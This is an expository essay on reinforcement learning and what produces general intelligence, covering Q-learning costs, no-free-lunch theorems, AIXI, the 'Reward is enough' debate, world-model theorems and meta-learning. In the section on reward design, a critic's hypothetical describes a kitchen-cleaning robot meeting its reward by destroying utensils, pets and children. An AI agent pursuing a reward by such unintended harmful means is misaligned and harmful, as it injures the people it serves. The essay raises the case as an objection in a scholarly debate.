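The first success teaches a simple Q-learner very little, because it raises only the entry for the 30th choice. To improve the entry for the 29th, the agent has to get the first 29 choices right by luck again, which takes about another 540 million attempts. It then has to do the same for the 28th, and so on, for a total of roughly 2.1 billion attempts. Experience replay, in which the agent stores its moves and learns from them repeatedly, avoids most of the roughly one billion attempts that follow the first success. One recorded success can then correct all 30 entries, but replay doesn't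 shorten the wait for that success.

The convergence theorem holds for this lock, since the table is finite and a randomly exploring agent will eventually try everything, but it gives no useful limit on how long that takes. Researchers have derived separate bounds on how much experience Q-learning needs. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* notes that classical Q-learning performs worse over long horizons than methods that plan with a model of the environment.

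### From one environment to many tasks

These guarantees concern one environment at a time. Liu and colleagues, for example, assume a fixed set of states, fixed probabilities of moving between them and a single reward function. A designer can fit several tasks into this framework by making the task part of the state. "Middle square, reward at the top" and "middle square, reward at the bottom" then have separate entries, and the theorem covers every task that the agent keeps practising. But the entries for a held-out task stay at their starting values, because the agent never visits those states. A network may give them reasonable values, but no convergence theorem guarantees this.

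In their last chapter, Sutton and Barto discuss ideas that might help, but warn that many of them go beyond what is reliably known. One is to give the agent auxiliary tasks, such as predicting how the pixels on its screen will change. The tasks share most of a network but have separate outputs, so features learned on an easy task can be used for a hard one. For instance, an agent that learns to predict and control its sensors over a few seconds might acquire part of the idea of an object. Sutton and Barto cite experiments from 2017 in which auxiliary tasks greatly accelerated learning on the main task, but add that they don't necessarily do so.

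An option, such as "walk to the door", is a policy with a rule for when to stop, and the agent can choose it as if it were a single action. If the agent at the lock already had two sequences for each block of ten switches, one of them correct, it would face eight combinations instead of a billion. This reduction comes entirely from the knowledge in the options, which the agent or its designer must first acquire. In 2018, Sutton and Barto considered it beyond the state of the art to build a single system that learns options, predicts their effects and plans with them.

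Reward design often takes trial and error. The textbook describes a simulated glider that had to learn to climb in rising air. When Reddy and colleagues rewarded it at the end of each flight for the height it had gained, it failed to learn. They then rewarded it every second, based on the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind, and learning largely settled after a few hundred flights.

Sutton and Barto suggest giving the agent a reasonable first guess at the value function instead of adding rewards for subgoals. Eric Wiewiora showed in 2003 that supplying such a guess is equivalent to Ng's safe form of reward shaping. They also describe starting with an easy problem and making it harder as the agent improves, an approach taken from the psychologist B. F. Skinner's work with animals. Designers usually choose the tasks, and the book lists getting agents to choose their own as an open problem.

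### Why transfer needs shared structure

Practice on old tasks can't help with a new one if they have nothing in common. David Wolpert and William Macready proved a precise version of this for search in the 1990s, known as the no-free-lunch theorems. All search methods that never repeat a guess perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems with equal weight.

For example, suppose a lock has three switches and eight possible combinations. The agent knows the first two settings and has to guess the third. The table shows how often two simple rules are right.

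| Possible locks | Copy the first switch | Choose the opposite of the first switch |
|---|---|---|
| All eight | 50% | 50% |
| Only those whose third switch matches the first | 100% | 0% |
| Only those whose third switch differs from the first | 0% | 100% |

If all eight combinations of a lock's three left-or-right settings are equally likely, knowing two settings leaves the third equally likely to be left or right, so no rule can predict it with better than 50% accuracy. A rule can do better only if some combinations are missing or rare and its predictions favor the more common ones.

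The same applies to the larger lock. Opening a thousand locks with unrelated random combinations does not help an agent open the next one. But if every lock from one manufacturer has the same first 20 settings, an agent that has learned those settings needs only about 1,000 random attempts to find the other ten.

General intelligence is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. They rule out an agent that does better than chance on average across all conceivable problems, weighted equally, but not one that is good at nearly everything people care about. Equal weighting gives most of the weight to worlds without any pattern, whereas real tasks share structure such as physical laws, objects and human language. The theorems do not establish how many training tasks an agent needs before it picks up this structure.

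### The ideal case

One alternative to equal weighting is to give simple environments more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter do this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which defines an agent's intelligence as a weighted sum of its performance in every environment that a computer program could generate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all such environments μ. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected total reward in μ, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ, so each additional bit halves an environment's weight.

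The measure grew out of AIXI, Hutter's earlier definition of an ideal agent. At each step, AIXI considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given the actions it took, and weights each program by 2^(−length). It then finds the plan with the highest average reward up to some horizon, where a plan can respond to later observations, and takes that plan's first action.

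AIXI is general by definition, because its sum includes every computable task from the start. It still has to explore, however. If the combination of the 30-switch lock is truly random, AIXI needs about 540 million attempts on average to find it, as does any other agent that never repeats a guess.

Nobody can build AIXI, since no program can calculate K for every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) call the measure "only asymptotically computable", so a practical test has to approximate it. AIXI's planning is also infeasible, since two actions and a horizon of 30 steps already give about a billion action sequences to compare.

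The more basic difficulty is that a program's length depends on the programming language. Suppose there were only three environments, and one agent did perfectly in the first while another did moderately well in all three.

| | Bits in language A | Bits in language B | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Environment 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.5 |
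| Environment 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **Score using A** | | | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| **Score using B** | | | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The specialist counts as more intelligent in language A and much less intelligent in language B. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths can differ by at most a fixed amount, set by the length of a program that translates between them. That amount can be large enough to reverse comparisons like this one.

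The choice of language can also ruin AIXI's behaviour. Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that some choices make AIXI almost certain that departing from a particular routine would end all future reward. As long as the routine yields some reward, AIXI sticks to it and never tests this false belief.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their emphasis on performance in a wide range of environments but rejects this justification. The objection seems fair, because the fact that an environment has a short description in some language is not in itself evidence that an agent will encounter it.

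Murphy lists several practical approximations to AIXI. In one from 2024, researchers used meta-learning to train a network on the output of randomly generated programs so that it would approximate the ideal predictor. An ordinary training set then replaces the infinite sum, and the patterns the network learns to expect depend on which programs the generator tends to produce.

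## The argument that one reward in a rich world is enough

In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues argue that to maximize one simple reward in a world as complex as the natural one, an agent would need most or all of the abilities people associate with intelligence. In their account, generality comes from the demands of a single environment, whereas AIXI is general because its formula covers every computable environment.

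"Reward is enough" was a response to the practice of giving each ability its own objective. Researchers had treated perception as labelling objects correctly, language as parsing sentences, and social intelligence as finding the equilibrium of a game. This left open how the separate abilities should fit together. The paper argues that a single reward would integrate them and explain why an agent has them. For example, being able to tell a crocodile from a log helps an animal avoid being eaten.

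### The argument step by step

1. Intelligence is the ability to achieve a variety of goals flexibly in different contexts.
2. A reward can represent a wide range of goals.
3. In a rich enough environment, an agent can't earn a high reward without abilities such as perception, memory, planning and social intelligence.
4. This is true of many different rewards, including very simple ones.
5. So an agent that maximises any of these rewards in such an environment will have those abilities.
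6. A powerful agent that learns by trial and error will come close enough to maximising its reward in practice.
7. So a powerful learning agent in a rich environment will become generally intelligent.

The reward-is-enough hypothesis extends step 5 to all intelligence, natural and artificial, and treats every ability as "subserving the maximisation of reward". It does not specify how to build the agent. Step 7 is the conjecture, and it depends on learning working in practice.

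Given steps 3 and 4, step 5 is nearly true by definition. If no agent can earn a high reward without memory, then an agent that earns a high reward has memory. Sutton, one of the paper's four authors, accepted a similar point in an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), saying that anything with a general ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". The empirical claims are about what real environments require (steps 3 and 4) and what learning can achieve (step 6).

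For step 2, the argument needs only one suitable reward in one rich world, even if the dispute over scalar rewards shows that some goals have none. The claim is that abilities appear even though nobody rewarded them, so the argument doesn't rest on the trivial point that a designer can get almost any behaviour by rewarding exactly that behaviour.

### What the reward contributes and what the world contributes

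Suppose a squirrel's reward is not being hungry. To earn it, the squirrel has to recognise good nuts, decide where to store them, remember where they are and bluff other squirrels about their location. The reward doesn't specify any of these abilities. The squirrel needs memory because it eats the nuts long after hiding them, and it needs to bluff because other squirrels steal.

Silver and colleagues' pebble collector is a more extreme case. It gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. At first it only has to pick pebbles up, but to collect many more, it would have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, and perhaps build a corporation. An agent rewarded for pebbles in the column of five squares would need to do none of this.

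AlphaZero provides evidence that a single reward can produce many skills. Its reward was 0 until the end of the game, then 1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had worked separately on openings, shape, tactics and endgames in Go. AlphaZero learned all of these from wins and losses, found new openings, and played safe when it was ahead. In chess, the same reward and algorithm led to different skills, such as keeping the king safe, so the difference in skills must have come from the game.

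The choice of reward still matters somewhat. Silver and colleagues describe the emergence of intelligence as "quite robust" to that choice, which seems about right for rewards like the pebble collector's, where there is always another pebble to get. An agent that received 1 for its first pebble and nothing afterwards would have no reason to learn anything beyond how to get that pebble.

An agent may also earn its reward in a way the designer did not intend. Silver and colleagues expect a robot rewarded for kitchen cleanliness to learn enough social intelligence to encourage children to make less mess. Glukhov replies in *Reward is not enough* (2022) that the robot could instead destroy the utensils, the pets and the children. A person would have to impose constraints to prevent this, so some of the intelligence would come from outside the robot. This is a serious objection to deploying such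 a robot but a weaker one to the claim about intelligence, since a robot that overcame a family's resistance would need a good deal of perception and planning. The example still shows that it is hard to say in advance which abilities a reward requires.

### One stream of experience instead of many tasks

Silver and colleagues expect an agent to generalise within a continuing stream of interaction with one complex environment, and they do not propose training it on a set of separate tasks. Their example is an animal that eats fruit. It may come to a new tree every day, get injured, live through a drought or face an invasive species, and each time it must draw on past experience. Its life is not divided into labelled tasks, and what it meets next depends partly on what it does now. On this view, general intelligence is what such an agent needs to forage, fight and flee in pursuit of one overall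 reward. The paper lists using multiple environments as one of the ways researchers modify the standard problem.

Multi-task training is therefore an engineered substitute for the rich world in the argument. The formal difference is small, since the task can be part of the state. But a stream that jumped at random between a thousand unrelated video games would lack most of what the argument relies on. A real animal meets the same places, objects and rivals while foraging and while fleeing, so what it learns in one situation helps in the other. It also has to set priorities, because its activities compete for limited time.

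In a typical task set, the designer decides when each task begins and ends, what counts as success and how much practice the agent gets. This lets the agent retry a task thousands of times, and researchers can keep some tasks out of training to test it. But the results of such training, good or bad, are only indirect evidence about what an agent would learn in a single rich world.

Vamplew and colleagues accept that an agent with a scalar reward might generalise to new situations, but expect it to struggle when given new tasks. A pebble collector that could run a corporation would have plenty of transferable skills, but it would use them to get pebbles. Perhaps someone could get it to do their accounts by offering it pebbles, which would make accounting another subgoal. But it would have to be fairly intelligent already to understand the offer and expect to receive the pebbles.

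### Whether learning gets there

Silver and colleagues do not guarantee sample efficiency, and say that how fast and how much an agent learns will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into it. Sutton described the limit to Hanson by saying that reward is enough for the problem, "not for the solution".

"Reward Is Enough" argues that if an agent can continually improve its reward, it must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. This doesn't follow, because an agent can keep improving forever and still gain little in total. Suppose a pebble collector gathers 100 pebbles a day by hand, then raises its daily total by 10, then by 5, then by 2.5, and so on. It keeps improving but never reaches 120 a day. A quarry would yield far more, but to open one the collector might have to give up pebbles for months, and a method that follows small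 improvements may never try that.

Silver and colleagues also consider whether one number per step is too little information to learn from. They reply that an agent can get more out of its experience. Value estimates provide feedback between rewards, a learned model of the world lets the agent plan, and watching other agents can speed up learning. These methods are sensible, but on the 30-switch lock, neither value estimates nor a learned model would help before the first success.

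### What AlphaZero's designers supplied

Herbert Roitblat argues in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* that much of AlphaZero's success came from its designers. They gave it the rules, the board position as input, move probabilities as output, and a tree search for looking ahead, and they had it play against itself. It never had to discover that it was playing a game, that players take turns, or that throwing the board on the floor was not a legal move. Roitblat sees no evidence that AlphaZero could have learned Monopoly.

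Roitblat compares this with a dispute from the 1980s. Rumelhart and McClelland had built a network that learned the past tenses of English verbs, apparently through a general learning mechanism. Lachter and Bever then showed that the network's encoding of word sounds already contained the information it needed. Roitblat thinks the same problem affects reward in general, because reward can select among the available actions but can't create new ones. A mouse in a cave, for example, does not learn to fly and use sonar. In his view, a general intelligence would have to formulate its own representations of problems, but human designers still do this for current systems.

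Roitblat is right about what AlphaZero was given, and that weakens the example considerably. But Silver and colleagues do allow for prior knowledge, which they say comes from evolution in animals and from design in machines. A newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn. The claim that reward can't create alternatives also seems too strong, since AlphaZero was given the moves but worked out new openings from them itself.

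A good representation makes the search short enough to succeed. So Roitblat's objection counts mostly against the conjecture that learning will work, and much less against the claim that a rich environment requires intelligence.

### Circularity and the parallel with behaviourism

Roitblat also considers the argument circular because it defines intelligence as achieving goals, measures success at goals by reward, and then explains intelligence as the result of maximising reward. He compares it to a Molière character's explanation that opium causes sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

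This is a fair description of step 5, but not of step 3, which could turn out to be false. For example, researchers could train agents with and without memory in the same maze, and if both earned the same reward, that maze would not require memory. But Silver and colleagues report no such tests for the squirrel or the kitchen robot, and say only which abilities each must "presumably" have.

The objection is stronger when the hypothesis is used to explain intelligence that already exists. In 1979, the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin warned against assuming that every feature of an organism is an adaptation. They pointed to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the decorated, roughly triangular spaces where arches meet. The spandrels look like part of the plan, but they are a by-product of the architect's choice to use arches. Some human abilities might likewise be by-products.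 Hanson asked Sutton what reward there could be in singing or writing, and Sutton answered that simple goals can lead to enormous complexity. That is true, but any ability can be explained this way if one is free to postulate a reward for it after the fact.

The linguist Noam Chomsky made a similar complaint in 1959 about the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's account of language. If someone looks at a painting and says "Dutch", Skinner has to assume that the person was once rewarded for saying that word in the presence of some feature of the painting. He could have given the same kind of explanation if the person had said "hideous" or suggested lunch.

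Silver and colleagues argue that their view differs from behaviourism because an RL agent can construct and use internal state. Glukhov answers that even radical behaviourists allowed internal states but treated them as secondary. Sutton makes a better case in his reply to Hanson, where he says that RL researchers spend their time on what goes on inside the agent, including its values, policies and models. But *Reward is enough* deliberately leaves open how the agent works, and Abel and colleagues say it is important to find out whether reward can produce the right attributes of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

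Chomsky's complaint does not apply to artificial agents, because their designers specify the reward in advance. The objection is therefore stronger against the hypothesis about explaining intelligence than against the conjecture about building it.

### The evidence from evolution

Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success can be seen as one reward that drove the emergence of natural intelligence. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith had already defended a related idea, the environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to let an agent deal with environmental complexity (Godfrey-Smith 2012, *Naturalism and teleology*).

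Yet most organisms survive without anything like general intelligence. Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that plants contain about 450 of the 550 billion tonnes of carbon in living things. Bacteria account for 70, animals for 2 and humans for 0.06. Glukhov uses the dominance of plants and bacteria to argue that reproductive success does not drive evolution towards intelligence. Biomass is a crude measure of reproductive success, since about 70% of plant biomass is stems and trunks. Humans also outweigh all wild mammals almost nine to one. Still, natural selection has acted on all these organisms on the same planet, and very few became intelligent.

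The paper's definitions allow a reply, because they count an agent's body as part of its environment. An oak and a squirrel on the same hillside therefore have different environments. The oak has no muscles, so planning would do little for it. But if a "rich" environment is one in which an agent needs intelligence to earn a high reward, the claim becomes true by definition again. To make the claim informative, its defenders need an independent account of when an environment requires cognition.

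Biologists have worked out parts of such an account. In 2024, Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, in *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition*, modelled a jellyfish that can either swim briskly all the time or flee only when it senses a predator. Constant swimming needs no information. Sensing saves energy when no predator is near, but the jellyfish will sometimes miss one, and sensors are expensive (a blowfly's retina uses 8% of its energy). Sensing pays if

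savings from not fleeing needlessly − losses from missed predators > cost of the sensor.

Suppose a predator is near a jellyfish 20% of the time, fleeing needlessly lowers the jellyfish's fitness by 1 unit, and missing a predator lowers it by 10. Compared with always fleeing, a sensor that gives a false alarm 25% of the time when no predator is near and misses 10% of predators saves 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 = 0.6 units and loses 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.2. The sensor is worth having if building and running it lowers fitness by less than 0.4 units. If it misses 30% of predators, the loss rises to 0.6, and the jellyfish gains nothing from it even if building and running it doesn't lower fitness at all. In the model, a jellyfish can partly make up for a poor sensor by fleeing at weaker signals.

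Learning is also less likely to evolve when it brings little benefit. *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulated populations of 1,000 animals that chose food using small neural networks, mostly for 50,000 generations. Efficient learning evolved readily, but it was less likely to evolve in nearly constant environments, where inherited behaviour was good enough, or in animals whose lives were too short to make up for the time spent learning.

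These models support a conditional version of step 3, in which a complex, changing world favours cognition when information is reliable and easy enough to obtain and the agent lives long enough to use it. But they concern simple abilities, and getting from those to general intelligence is a much larger step. Dornhaus argues in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"* that life elsewhere might well evolve into good problem-solvers that learn and use tools, without becoming "intelligent" in the way people usually imagine aliens.

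Evolution also differs from an agent that learns during its own lifetime. Vamplew and colleagues point out that evolution optimises for reproduction, while the animals it produces pursue food, water and company and need not represent reproduction as a goal. Silver and colleagues partly anticipate this, suggesting that maximising fitness may explain the brain a baby starts with, while learning from an internal reward explains how it becomes an adult's. But in that case, the rewards humans learn from are the result of a very long search by evolution. A designer who specifies a reward for collecting pebbles skips that search, so the choice of reward could greatly affect how quickly an agent learns, even if it has little effect on which abilities the best possible agent would have.

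### Prediction, imitation and fixed data

Silver and colleagues also explain why they don't expect other kinds of learning to be enough. An agent can use prediction to learn what will happen, but not to decide what to do. Supervised learning from human data could reproduce many human abilities, but it can't be enough for an agent that has to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments. Even a large fixed dataset is most useful for problems whose solutions it already largely contains. For example, recordings of squirrels collecting nuts are unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. An agent that interacts with the world can find and correct the gaps in its knowledge. Silver and Sutton have since based a research programme on this point.

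These arguments show that prediction or imitation is incomplete on its own, but not that an agent should learn everything from reward. The squirrel recordings contain no nut harvester, but a library of engineering textbooks contains most of what is needed to design one. An agent that had already learned from those books might need only modest trial and error to get the machine working.

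## What success on many tasks requires an agent to learn

Silver and colleagues used examples such as the squirrel to argue that an agent needs certain abilities to succeed in a rich world. Researchers have since proved that agents that succeed at many different goals must have one of these abilities, an internal model of the environment. Older work shows how training on many tasks can give an agent its own learning procedure. Both are reasons to think that a wide enough range of tasks forces an agent to acquire general mechanisms instead of a separate trick for each task.

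### Reading a world model from an agent's choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that does well enough on sufficiently varied multi-step goals has a model of its environment encoded in its policy. This model gives the approximate probability of each next state, given the current state and action. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) points out that researchers use "world model" loosely, applying it to video generators and learned simulators too.

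Two numbers describe the agent's competence. The goal depth n is the number of sub-goals the agent has to achieve in sequence. The failure rate δ limits how far the agent may fall short of the best possible policy. If the best policy achieves a goal 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, the agent must achieve it at least 72% of the time. This limit applies to every goal up to depth n, including goals the agent can meet in more than one way.

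The proof uses these either-or goals. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door that opens 70% of the time. An experimenter gives it a goal that it can meet in either of two ways:

- press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times;
- press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open more than k times.

The robot has to pick a button before it touches the door, so it should pick the one with the likelier outcome.

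| k | Opens at most k times | Opens more than k times | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | blue |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | blue |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | red |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | red |

As k rises, the best robot switches from blue to red at 7, which gives an estimate of 7/10 for the door. The experimenter needs only the robot's first move for each k, and doesn't have to watch the door or inspect the robot's insides. A robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must switch at the same point, because pressing the wrong button at 6 or 7 would reduce its chance of success by far more than a tenth. A robot with a failure rate of 0.5 could switch at 6, 7 or 8, so the estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

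More pushes give a finer estimate. A goal with N pushes has depth 2N + 1, since the robot must first press a button and then, for each push, get to the door and obtain the right result. If p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, Richens and colleagues show that

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For an event with a probability of 0.5, the largest possible errors are:

| Goal depth | Attempts | Error at δ = 0.1 | Error at δ = 0.9 |
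|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 101 | 50 | 0.075 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 500 | 0.024 | 0.071 |

An error bound of 0.71 is uninformative, since a blind guess of 0.5 can't be off by more than 0.5. But at depth 1,001, even an agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate must encode a fairly accurate model. The bound is less useful for rare events. For an event with a probability of 1%, the bound at depth 101 and δ = 0.1 is about 0.015, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

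### What the theorem assumes

The environment must have finitely many states and at least two actions, and its transition probabilities must not change over time. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, which rules out accidents it can't undo. It must also see the full state and choose its actions without randomness.

The competence requirement is the hardest to meet. The proof needs only about one either-or goal per value of k for each transition, not every goal up to depth n. But even a small world with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 possible transitions, so testing each with 50 attempts takes about 100,000 goals.

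In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) proved that if a deterministic policy uses only the current state and the goal, and is not optimal, it will exceed any given failure rate below 1 on some deep enough goal. Small shortfalls can compound. An agent that does one step 90% as well as possible has about 48% of the best chance of doing it seven times in a row, and 0.5% of the best chance of doing it fifty times. Lu and colleagues therefore give guarantees for single transitions. For example, an agent that is reliable on goals involving a website's login step must have a good model of that step, but may have a poor model of the rest of the site. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that are competent with only some of the available actions.

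Richens and colleagues also tested agents that violate the competence assumption. They trained agents on records of random behaviour in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their average error shrank with goal depth at about the rate in the formula. This suggests the theorem may be relevant to imperfect agents, though an environment with 20 states is tiny.

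Agents that pursue only immediate goals do not need a model. If one key opens a door 60% of the time and another 30% of the time, an agent trying to open the door on the next step needs to know only that the first key is better, and it would make the same choice if the figures were 99% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that the policy of an optimal agent of this kind can reveal nothing about the size of the probabilities. An agent needs a model when its goals take several steps, because it then has to weigh one chain of uncertain events against another.

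### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 2026) removes two of the assumptions. The first extension covers agents that choose at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the red and blue buttons would always achieve at least half the best success rate, and its choices would reveal nothing. Below one half, the agent has to favour the better button whenever the difference is large enough. The guarantee is weaker, however. For an event with a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest error at depth 101 rises from 0.075 to about 0.12.

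The second extension covers agents that can't see the full state. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. After pressing a button, the robot can wander at random and will eventually push the door often enough, so only its first decision matters. It may even achieve the goal without noticing. Cifuentes points out that the result could fail if slow agents were penalised, and that it does fail in some environments if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of to the true state. The extension therefore doesn't prove that an agent can learn a world it can't see.

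Cifuentes also simplified the goals. Suppose the robot can try either to make the sticky door open several times in a row or to make it fail once. If it prefers three openings to one failure, then p³ ≥ 1 − p, where p is the probability that the door opens, so p is at least 0.68. If it also prefers one failure to four openings, p is at most 0.72, so the two choices have narrowed p to a range of 0.04.

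Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaced the performance requirement on every goal with one on average performance over a set of test goals, which is closer to how researchers measure agents. As a result, the conclusion also holds only on average, and only for what the goals test. An agent can do well without distinguishing two situations if no goal depends on the difference.

### From competence to reward

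All these proofs start with an agent that already succeeds at many goals and show that its policy must contain a model. None of them shows that training on reward produces such an agent. They would apply equally to an agent that learned by imitation or one that a programmer wrote by hand. If reward-driven training stalls before the agent succeeds at many goals, the proofs don't apply to it.

Richens and colleagues do suggest how training could lead to generality. To do well on varied training tasks, an agent has to learn a model, and a good model contains enough information to work out a policy for any other well-defined goal in the same environment. The weak point is that an agent may contain this information without being able to use it. In the example with ten pushes, the robot's answers are blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 on. A robot that had memorised these answers would encode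 the probability of 0.7, which an outsider could extract and use for planning, but the robot itself might be unable to use the door for anything else. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy contains a model, not that the agent plans with it.

But memorising gets harder as the range of goals grows. Cifuentes notes that the number of goals of depth n grows doubly exponentially with n, so no network of realistic size could store a separate answer for each. A compact model that generates the answers would need much less storage. This seems to me the best reason to expect broad training to produce general machinery, but it only concerns what would fit in the network. Learning might instead produce shortcuts that handle the training goals and little else.

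The theorem also implies that learning to succeed at a wide range of long goals is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the environment, whatever the training method. If the environment is too complex or unpredictable to model accurately, training can't guarantee success on such goals.

### How reward can train a learning procedure

A world model helps an agent pursue new goals in a familiar environment. In a new environment, the agent has to find out how things work, and memory lets it do this without changing its weights.

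An agent gets ten pulls on each of many slot machines with two arms. On each machine, one arm, chosen at random, always pays 1 and the other always pays 0. Any policy without memory earns 5 per machine on average, because neither arm is better across machines. A policy with memory can try an arm, stay with it if it pays and switch if it doesn't. It earns 0.5 on average from the first pull and 9 from the rest, for a total of 9.5.

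The winning arm keeps changing, so training can't store it in the weights, but it can store the rule "stay after a win, switch after a loss", which is a small learning algorithm. Two groups proposed this form of meta-learning in 2016, one in *RL²* and the other, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

Both used recurrent networks, which carry a set of numbers called the hidden state from one step to the next. *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) describes how the network receives the latest observation and reward, updates its hidden state and chooses an action. An ordinary RL algorithm slowly adjusts the weights over many tasks to increase total reward. After training, the weights can stay fixed, so that all learning on a new task takes place in the hidden state. Wang and colleagues stress that the learning algorithm the network acquires this way can be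 quite different from the RL algorithm that trained the network.

*An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes later work by Wang's group in which the trained network learned faster or slower depending on how quickly its environment was changing. The network also behaved as if it were planning with a model in a task psychologists use to detect such planning, although the algorithm that trained it used no model.

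*Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) explains that this kind of training can make a network approximate the Bayes-optimal policy, which makes the best possible use of the evidence given how common each task is. This assumes that the network is expressive enough and that training finds the global optimum, which nobody can normally guarantee. In practice, according to the 2020 survey, these networks performed almost as well as asymptotically optimal algorithms on simple tasks, while complex tasks still needed further research.

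The learned procedure is also specific to the tasks that shaped it. Suppose the winning arm now alternates after every pull. An agent that stays after a win and switches after a loss will choose the wrong arm on every pull after the first. It earns 0.5 on average, compared with 5 for guessing and 9.5 for the opposite rule. This is a small example of the no-free-lunch result. A designer who wants an agent that can handle both kinds of machine has to train it on both. DeepMind's Adaptive Agent took this approach much further with generated tasks. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the background to that agent.

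### When an agent cannot do without memory

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) connect memory with world models. They prove that if two hidden versions of an environment require different actions in the same place, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must arrive there with a different memory in each. Otherwise it would act the same way in both and be wrong in one.

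The test environment, ForkWorld, is a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether its goal is at the upper or the lower end, but in half of the episodes the controls for up and down are secretly swapped. An agent without memory can't reliably succeed more than half the time, but one with memory can try a move, see which way it went and turn back if necessary.

| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
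| No memory | 19% |
| Last three steps as input | 88% |
| Recurrent network, sees positions | 75% |
| Recurrent network, also sees its own actions | 78% |
| No memory, told whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Recurrent network, told whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

The agent without memory did much worse than guessing. The two versions of the environment pulled its value estimates in opposite directions, and it often stayed at the fork until time ran out. Yamin and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. When the agents first reached the fork, the classifier did no better than chance. Once the agents with memory had tried one arm and come back, it was at least 97% accurate.

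In the last row of the table, the recurrent network did no better than 78% even when it was told the answer, so missing information can't explain all its failures. The task required memory and the network had the capacity for it, but training still didn't reliably produce the solution, even in a world with only one corridor and one fork.

### How many training tasks, and how similar

An agent can learn the rule for the slot machine from two machines, one of each kind, but no number of locks is enough if their combinations are unrelated. Between these extremes, the number of tasks an agent needs depends on what the tasks share, and similarity in the everyday sense is a poor guide to that number.

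In *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove that finding a policy that does well on average across very similar tasks can take exponentially many trials. The tasks have the same states and actions, the actions have the same effects, and the rewards differ only slightly at each step. Each task is easy to solve on its own, and a single policy is optimal in all of them from the starting state. Even so, with two choices at each of 30 steps, finding a policy that does well on average can take on the order of a billion trials.

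As a small example of what can go wrong, suppose an agent faces one of two tasks and doesn't know which. If it goes right at the first fork, it earns a reward of 1 in either task. If it goes left, it reaches a second fork, where going left earns 1 in the first task and going right earns 1 in the second.

| First move | Best possible in task 1 | Best possible in task 2 | Best average for one policy |
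|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Left | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

An agent that solves each task separately will find both first moves equally good. Only the right-hand route works for both tasks, but the separate solutions don't show this. With 30 such forks, there can be about a billion routes, only one of which works for both tasks.

The small differences in reward are enough because they add up over many steps. If the total reward is at most 1 and rewards differ by no more than 0.001 per step, any policy's total over 30 steps differs between tasks by at most 0.03, so a good policy for one task is good for all. If rewards differ by about 1/30 per step, the difference can be as large as the whole reward. Meta-learning doesn't avoid the problem. Malik and colleagues show that training an agent to solve new tasks substantially faster can also take exponentially many trials.

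The outlook improves greatly if one policy is nearly optimal in every task from every state, and not only from the start. This rules out the second fork in the example, where the two tasks call for opposite moves. The agent can then build its policy one step at a time. At each step it samples a number of tasks, estimates how well each action could turn out in each of them, and takes the action with the best average. If H is the number of steps, A the number of actions, ε the acceptable loss and δ now the chance that the method fails, it is enough to sample

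(H²/ε²) × ln(2HA/δ)

tasks per step. For 30 steps with two actions, a loss of at most 0.1 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 700,000 per step, or 21 million in all. For 60 steps the total is about 183 million. That is roughly nine times as many, whereas the number of possible routes grows by a factor of a billion.

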